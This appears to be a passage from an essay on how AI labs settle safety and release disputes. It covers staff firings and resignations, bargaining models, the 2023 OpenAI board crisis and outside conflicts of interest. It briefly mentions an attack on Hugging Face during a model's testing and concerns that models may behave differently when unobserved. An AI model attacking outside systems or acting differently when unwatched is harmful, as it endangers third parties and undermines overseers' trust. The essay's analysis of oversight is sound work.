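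The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with outsiders, although it had assigned him to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

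Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, since model designs are among its most valuable secrets and disappearing messages are hard to check. But three critics lost their jobs at the same hour, apparently for different reasons, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the most serious allegation. Outsiders had similar doubts after Ryan Beiermeister was dismissed earlier in the year.

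SB 53 might not help the three much. Balesni's conversation with a board member could count as a protected report if he reasonably believed he was describing a catastrophic risk. A conversation with Greenblatt wouldn't count, because Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI.

Colleagues have to decide whether to speak up without knowing who is right. Korbak said some had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set out how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would say this whether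 or not it meant it, and that clear rules would be an early test of whether it did.

Anthropic has already written part of such a rule. In its agreement with METR, it told employees to share information except in certain categories, including model designs. Researchers may dislike these exceptions, but they know about them before they start talking.

Like OpenAI, xAI faces such an allegation. A former engineer has sued the company in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

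### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on the capability side at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and reports that he called for labs to coordinate, perhaps through a temporary ban on making models more capable.

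Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before receiving any of his shares, which made it harder to accuse him of seeking money or publicity for the company. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His warning was about what the race would eventually make companies do, so we can learn little from it about how Anthropic settles particular disputes.

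David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a few weeks later was more closely connected to release decisions. He had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that the failures this approach accepts become more dangerous as models become more capable, so AI companies now need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

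The argument for iterative deployment depends on whether companies reduce the chance of a fault faster than the potential harm grows. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of a fault that would cause $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $4 million. Lessons from each release halve the chance of a fault in the next model, but greater capability triples the harm. The expected loss rises to $6 million for the second model (0.2 × $30 million) and $9 million for the third (0.1 × $90 million). If the harm grew by only 50% each time, the expected loss would fall to $3 million and then $2.25 million. Iterative deployment can therefore work well for years and then become a bad policy because the harm starts growing faster, even if companies are still as good at fixing faults.

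OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also promised more outside evaluation and better monitoring, Mint reports. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply. But a company can hold back a model only if it notices the danger, and Robinson worried most about mistakes that nobody catches in time.

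Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, only partly supports his argument. It happened during testing, so a stricter rule about public release wouldn't have prevented it, but it does support his broader complaint about learning by trial and error. OpenAI's supporters can reply that some faults are hard to find without users. Robinson wants companies to hold off on building much more capable models until new science can show that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, which could take a very long time.

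### Should people who care about safety leave?

On 8 October, a few days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told safety-minded staff at the leading labs to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he accepted that there were real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved, and asked readers to consider whether they were doing the same.

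Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds safer AI and wants to recruit such people. That doesn't make him wrong, and staff who conclude that they should stay have an interest too, usually a much larger salary.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a prominent example of someone who stayed. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan. He kept his job, so at Anthropic, at least, staff didn't have to keep quiet to stay. People who stay can also affect particular launches in ways that outsiders can't. Almost nobody outside Anthropic knew there was a problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so outsiders couldn't have asked for more time to test it.

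How much a person achieves by staying depends on who would replace them. Suppose that at each launch a tester has a 5% chance of getting a serious fault fixed that everyone else would have missed. Over ten launches, she has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. If her replacement would have a 4% chance each time, the lab would still have about a 34% chance without her, so staying adds only 6 or 7 percentage points. If the replacement would have a 1% chance, staying adds about 30 points. Similarly, the easier a capability researcher is to replace, the less their departure slows the lab.

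Staff can also lose influence without leaving. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, described officials who opposed the war but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon similarly described lab staff who accept that the race is happening, put their heads down and try to make their own work safe.

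Staff can protect themselves by deciding in advance what would make them leave. A tester might plan to resign if executives twice overrule a written objection without answering it. Like capability thresholds, such rules are easier to set before a launch than during one, but they are also easy to change when they would apply.

### When a threat to leave works

A threat to resign is credible only if the person would rather leave than stay after losing the argument. Suppose a researcher would give up $2 million in unvested shares by quitting, and avoiding a launch she considers reckless is worth $500,000 to her. Her manager can guess that she is bluffing. If the shares had vested and she could keep them, she might well leave. Labs therefore have reason to be careful about long vesting periods, which keep critics in their jobs but make their threats to resign less believable.

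Money makes a public warning less convincing. Kokotajlo and Coxon were easier to believe because they stood to lose a lot by speaking or leaving. CBS News reports in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that many Anthropic employees became rich when the company listed its shares in November 2026. They can now afford to leave, which strengthens their threats to do so, but a resignation is weaker proof of sincerity when the person is already rich.

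For a threat to quit to work, the lab must also lose more from the departure than from giving way. If a delay costs $20 million and replacing the researcher costs $3 million, even a believable threat fails. Seven people leaving together would cost $21 million, just more than the delay. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure on labs works partly because labs fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, making it harder to hire and keep talent. But executives may refuse even when giving way would be cheaper, because they expect more threats if they concede.

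Acting together is therefore more promising than acting alone, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 when most of them threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. Mowshowitz quotes Wang as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that the signers were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The petition didn't threaten resignations, though, and signing is much easier than quitting.

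Staff also have to make their threats before the decision and ask for something the company can give. Coxon called for a slowdown across the industry, which Anthropic couldn't deliver alone. His resignation may have influenced the wider debate, since Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed slower development soon afterwards. But the report on the Hugging Face attack had come out only days before he left, so it's hard to tell how much he contributed.

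Without these conditions, resigning may just remove the dissenter. For example, three of a lab's five reviewers might favour delaying a launch. If one of the three resigns in protest over an earlier decision and the lab appoints someone who prefers to launch, the vote changes from 3–2 for delay to 3–2 for launch.

The loss is smaller if the person moves somewhere that can still examine the lab. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was pessimistic about slowing AI while nobody outside the companies could see the most advanced work, and that he wanted to show independent checks were possible. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but METR's access still depends on what each lab allows. After METR and Redwood Research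 staff spent time inside OpenAI assessing its safety systems, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

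## When do outside interests make agreement impossible?

Most of the disputes described so far ended in a settlement, even if a lopsided one, because colleagues usually lose more by fighting than by giving way a little. But someone with an outside interest, such as shares, a job offer, an important customer or a cause, may gain more from a breakdown than from any terms their colleagues can offer.

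### Why people fight when a deal would be cheaper

Political scientists have studied war as the extreme case of failed agreement. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever borders it would produce. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why sensible leaders still fail to reach such agreements.

One obstacle to agreement is private information. Leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they have reason to exaggerate both. In a lab, each team has the same reason to exaggerate its chances of persuading the chief executive.

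Agreement can also fail because one side can't rely on the other's promises. For example, a safety team might accept an on-time launch to selected customers if the deployment team promises to finish more tests before opening the model to everyone. Once the small launch has gone well, the deployment team has a strong incentive to skip the tests. The safety team can foresee this, so it may refuse a deal that both teams would prefer to a fight.

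Fearon's remaining answer is that some stakes can't be divided, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds this the least convincing because most disputes between states have several parts, and states can add side payments or take turns. If they still can't divide something, he blames domestic politics rather than the stake itself. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a problem of unreliable promises. Two princes could draw lots for the throne instead of fighting, but the loser might fight anyway.

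Labs routinely divide releases by date, customer and safeguard, although a release can look indivisible because the public either has the model or doesn't. When a release dispute seems all or nothing, it makes sense to check whether someone's outside interest has made it so.

### The people behind the negotiators

Putnam (1988) compares diplomacy to playing at two tables. A national leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home at the other. Putnam uses "win-set" to mean all the agreements that people at home would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. He took part of the idea from Walton and McKersie, who had noticed that union negotiators also have to bargain with their own members.

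A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator who can honestly say "my people would never accept that" often gets better terms. But if both sides shrink their win-sets, there may be nothing left to agree on. Suppose a deployment team could accept a delay of up to three weeks, and a safety team needs at least one. The head of deployment promises an investor that the delay won't exceed two weeks, which helps her side by ruling out the longest delays. The head of safety then promises his testers at least two and a half weeks. Both have strengthened their own positions, but no delay is now acceptable to both.

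Putnam also distinguishes people who break a promise by choice from people who can't keep it. A head of deployment may sincerely agree to wait, and then an investor may persuade the chief executive to launch. The safety team will find it hard to tell this from cheating, especially since someone who is cheating can also claim to have had no choice.

Outside interests matter because people who have little to lose if talks break down accept fewer deals. A researcher with three job offers risks little by being stubborn, as does a manager who expects the chief executive to take her side.

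Outside interests can also make agreement easier. Putnam found that a negotiator sometimes has silent allies on the other side. In a lab, salespeople who deal with banks might quietly welcome a strict safeguard that the safety team wants, because their customers want it too.

### A points table with no deal

In the earlier worked example, the deployment team expected 45 points from an appeal to the chief executive, and the safety team expected 15. Three of the eight packages were acceptable to both teams.

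In this example, an outside interest on each side raises both teams' fallbacks. The head of deployment will get a bonus if the model launches to the full public, which raises deployment's value for giving everyone access by 40 points, from 15 to 55. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the chief executive would order that launch, so her team's fallback rises by 32 points (0.8 × 40), from 45 to 77. The head of safety could resign publicly, which would draw attention to the danger and earn him respect among people who share his concerns. Resigning is worth 40 points, so safety's fallback rises from 15 to 40.

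| Launch | Access | Compute | Deployment (needs 77) | Safety (needs 40) | Who refuses? |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| On time | Everyone | 2% | 115 | 0 | Safety |
| On time | Everyone | 6% | 105 | 25 | Safety |
| On time | Selected | 2% | 60 | 45 | Deployment |
| On time | Selected | 6% | 50 | 70 | Deployment |
| Late | Everyone | 2% | 65 | 20 | Both |
| Late | Everyone | 6% | 55 | 45 | Deployment |
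| Late | Selected | 2% | 10 | 65 | Deployment |
| Late | Selected | 6% | 0 | 90 | Deployment |

No package satisfies both teams, but they could have reached a deal if only one of the outside interests had been present. With the bonus but no rewarding way to resign, safety would have accepted an on-time launch to everyone with 6% of compute, a package worth 25 points to it. With a rewarding way to resign but no bonus, both teams would have accepted an on-time launch to selected customers. Under Nash's rule, safety would also have received the 6% of compute in that case.

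Suppose the teams compromise on access by launching on time to half the customers, with 6% of compute for evaluations. The bonus pays nothing for half a launch, so deployment gets only 57.5 points and refuses. If the bonus grew in proportion to access, the same package would give deployment 77.5 points and safety 47.5, and both would accept. As Fearon would expect, access is indivisible here only because of how the bonus is written.

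A side payment would also produce a deal. An on-time launch to everyone with 6% of compute gives the deployment team 28 points more than it needs and leaves the safety team 15 short. If the deployment team gave up 20 points to provide the safety team with permanent posts worth 20, both would have more than they need. But a safety team that drops its objection in return for jobs has accepted something close to a bribe. The public would still get the launch that worried the team, so having no agreement may be better in such a case.

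### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and by late Tuesday he had his job back. Outside interests did much to decide the outcome, even though OpenAI had designed its board to keep them out.

A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no seat on the board, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and its independent directors held no shares. Natasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice reports.

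OpenAI (2023) said it dismissed Altman mainly because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". McCauley later described complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board thought Altman was misrepresenting what others had said in order to get his way. She added that relationships with investors had made the board's concerns worse, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes a Business Insider report.

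The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal still matters for release decisions, because directors can't oversee launches if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

Several outsiders had a stake in the result. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a sale of employee shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in its final stages. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to The Information. If employees had sold all of the first $1 billion, the 770 staff would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though other shareholders could sell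 too.

Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and depended on its technology. On Sunday, it offered jobs to Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

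By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that all the directors resign, two new independent directors join the board, and Altman and Brockman return. Investors were considering legal action, customers were approaching Anthropic and other competitors, and the head of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

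In Putnam's terms, Microsoft's offer made a failure to agree much less harmful to the staff, who could keep their colleagues and their boss and change only their employer. They would still have lost money, since shares in an empty company would be worth very little. But accepting the directors' decision also threatened the share sale, so staff had a financial reason to insist on Altman's return.

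The directors weren't desperate for a deal either. According to the letter, reprinted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This follows from their duty, though it sounds reckless. Directors who believe that nobody can oversee a company building dangerous technology may reasonably think the world is better off without that company. The Irish Times reported that the board was prepared to test whether staff would quit.

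Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, was less willing to take the risk. On Monday he apologised and signed the letter, promising to do everything he could "to reunite the company" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The two sides could hardly divide the chief executive's job, but they could bargain over everything around it, and they reached an agreement mostly on Altman's terms. Altman returned without a seat on the board and agreed to a review of his conduct. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that he rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review concluded that the directors had had "broad discretion" to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

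### Why a safety researcher signed the letter

Rosie Campbell's testimony suggests that money alone may not explain why nearly all the staff signed the letter. Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed it, appeared in 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company.

Campbell thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. According to a longer version of the story on Sarkariforms, she told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to safety. She was unhappy with the result because she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

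Microsoft's offer had changed her options. Before it, staff could choose between Altman and a board that wanted closer oversight. Afterwards, the likely alternatives were Altman at OpenAI, with some kind of nonprofit board, or Altman at Microsoft without one. Someone who cared only about safety could sensibly prefer to have him at OpenAI. Mira Murati similarly feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reports.

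Campbell is one of the 747 people who signed, and she explained her decision two and a half years later. Others may have signed because of the shares, loyalty to Altman or pressure from colleagues, and we can't tell from the number of signatures how many had each motive.

The directors also seem to have misjudged what everyone else could do without an agreement. WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. They had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but they still lost. Staff could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and the directors had no comparable way of keeping the company running.

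Microsoft then had some influence over who replaced the directors. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to Askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

### Directors and executives with other stakes

OpenAI's current directors have more commercial ties than the independent directors of 2023 did. Not For Private Gain points out that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI also had a year from its October 2025 restructuring to find a second director, besides Zico Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026 it hadn't named one.

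A customer's interest may favor releasing a model sooner or making it safer first. A bank that uses ChatGPT may want the next model early, but it also wants one that won't leak its clients' data. The director's interest is most likely to cause trouble when the danger is to people who aren't customers.

The nonprofit also has a large financial interest. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would reduce the nonprofit's stake by about $2 billion. That money would otherwise fund charitable work, which makes the conflict harder to dismiss as greed. At the trial, Brockman disclosed a personal stake worth $30 billion, so the same 1% fall would cost him $300 million.

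Some outside interests are financial stakes in other companies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, and that Altman has a stake in all three. Someone who owns part of a chip supplier gains when AI companies buy more chips, so they have a reason to favour fast growth. But the trial coverage doesn't connect these investments to any release decision. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reports that the allegations led to an inquiry by a congressional committee, and that some state attorneys general asked for a federal review of Altman's investments.

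A planned stock market listing can put similar pressure on a whole company. Executives want good news and a new product to show investors before the listing, so they have reason to resist a long delay, but they also have reason to avoid an accident during that period. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that the nonprofit will still be able to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights.

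### Suppliers and governments

An investor can bargain harder if the lab also depends on it for computing power. Microsoft has been both investor and supplier to OpenAI. Sutskever explained the dependence at the trial: "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." A cloud company that sells access to a lab's models wants those models on time, and it can sometimes launch one itself, as happened in the Deployment Safety Board disputes.

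A supplier can influence a lab without a seat on its board. If executives know that it could slow the delivery of chips or favour another lab, they will consider its wishes before it states them. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has threatened to do either over a safety delay, but in 2023 it showed that it could quickly offer OpenAI's staff other jobs.

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to reject a deal that would let the US military use its Gemini models in classified operations. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees included directors and vice presidents, and that they objected in particular to the models being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google had proposed contract terms to restrict both uses.

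Terms like these can settle a dispute only if staff trust them, and secrecy makes that difficult. A safety researcher without clearance can't check how soldiers use the model. The government also has unusual bargaining power because it can be a lab's customer and can delay its releases. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

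### Safety staff have outside interests too

Critics argue that members of safety teams serve a cause rather than the company. City Journal makes this case in a hostile opinion piece about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The piece claims that some OpenAI employees who belonged to the movement tried to delay launches, and that the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that "the AI safety people" would destroy the company.

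The City Journal piece treats Altman's dismissal as the result of this conflict. WilmerHale's findings don't fit this explanation well, because the firm ruled out product safety and the pace of development as reasons. However, OpenAI published only a summary of the review. City Journal has a point about the directors' willingness to let the company fail, since people committed to a cause may accept losses that no ordinary manager would.

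Money can also affect how people judge a launch. For example, a tester may expect her next job to be at a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development. Her future colleagues will remember if she approves a launch that later goes wrong, but they may never find out if she blocks a harmless one. She could be sincere and still judge the evidence more harshly than someone who hopes to move into product management.

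Safety and deployment staff don't have equivalent interests. A safety reviewer's commitment to preventing catastrophes overlaps with the job, while a deployment manager's launch bonus pays the same whether or not the launch is safe. But a lab that asks deployment managers to disclose their bonuses could reasonably ask safety reviewers to disclose grants, job offers and outside roles. Beliefs should be treated differently, because a rule that excluded everyone with strong views on AI risk would exclude many of the people who understand it best.

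### What each remedy would change

The simplest remedy is recusal, where someone with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to others. In the points table, a negotiator without the bonus would expect 45 points from an appeal instead of 77, and two packages would become acceptable again. Recusal works well when only a few people have a conflict, but not when nearly everyone does. If a seat on the company's board disqualified OpenAI's nonprofit directors from safety decisions, only Kolter could have voted in September 2026. Recusal also fails if the person who steps aside still controls everyone else's pay.

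A mission-only duty, like the one in OpenAI's restructuring terms, changes the reasons directors may use but doesn't take away anyone's shares. It can help the teams agree only if the teams expect the directors to act on it. In the table, the head of deployment refuses a limited launch because she sees an 80% chance of getting a full one. If the directors' reputation led her to lower that estimate to 37.5%, her team's fallback would fall to 60 points, and she would have no reason to refuse an on-time launch to selected customers with 2% of compute.

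Directors who answer only to a mission can also go too far. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* argues that such guardians may harm investors and even the mission, because they are accountable to nobody and have no stake in the result. It suggests this is why a large majority of Anthropic's investors can remove the company's guardians. That rule protects the company against a reckless board, but it also means that guardians who seriously upset investors could lose their positions, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI without any such rule.

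The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals mainly with private information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
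- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of them.

An auditor could help two teams that distrust each other's claims. If the safety team says a safeguard is broken and the deployment team says it works, an auditor with no stake in the launch can test it. CNA reports that the companies' board committees aim to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

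The accord does much less about people's motives. It doesn't provide a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so an auditor could become as dependent on a lab as Boeing's inspectors were on Boeing. The committees' independence is also debatable. At OpenAI, for instance, the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

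The accord also creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Companies' voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 are a discouraging precedent. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under the next president, and only some said they would. Still, some companies had made progress on testing and security by then, although they might have done so without the commitments.

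### Slowing down together

Much of the pressure on a deployment team comes from other labs. If competitors also waited, the team would lose less by launching late. In the table, launching on time is worth 50 points to deployment, and a four-week delay is worth 20 to safety. If an on-time launch were worth only 15, the teams could instead gain by having deployment accept the delay in return for something else.

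Each lab would like its rivals to wait while it launches. Suppose two labs each gain 10 points if both delay a risky model. If only one delays, it loses 20 and the other gains 15. If neither delays, both get nothing. Whatever the other does, each lab is better off launching, so both launch and neither gets the 10 points.

Labs face this problem again with every model, which helps them sustain an agreement. A lab that secretly breaks the agreement gains 5 extra points once, but loses 30 if its rival finds out and refuses to delay the next three models. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Reliable inspections could therefore do more than friendly statements to keep labs in such an agreement.

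So far there have been more statements than inspections. In August 2026, Axios reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Toner suggested that pacing should mean giving labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. That is sensible because models need different amounts of testing, but a flexible promise is harder to check than a fixed delay.

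OpenAI's charter has long contained a stronger promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. The company would have to decide that a rival met this description, and then persuade its investors and staff to accept the consequences. Not For Private Gain has asked how OpenAI would keep this promise. If a rival is careless instead, a clause in OpenAI's framework gives the company a reason to lower its own requirements.

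### Outside interests that make labs safer

Outside interests can also support safety. Courts, customers and the public can give a deployment team reasons to be careful that it wouldn't otherwise have.

Liability can make a deal possible again. Suppose a launch to everyone would carry an expected lawsuit cost of 30 points, which the company subtracts from the launch bonus. Full access is then worth 25 points to the deployment team instead of 55, and the team's fallback drops from 77 to 53. An on-time launch to selected customers with 2% of compute gives deployment 60 points and safety 45, so both teams accept. The risk of lawsuits has made a full launch less attractive, even though the safety team hasn't persuaded anyone that the model is dangerous.

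A lab's reputation matters partly because it affects recruitment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some of its work in August 2026. Several senior safety staff had already left. The researchers' ability to get jobs elsewhere may have helped colleagues who wanted more time.

Customers are a less dependable source of pressure. In November 2023 they started looking for alternatives to OpenAI within three days, but they were reacting to the turmoil that followed the directors' attempt to control the chief executive. Customers can find it hard to tell a board that is stopping a dangerous launch from one that is causing chaos.

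Lawsuits also give a company's owners too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, even if every victim could sue.
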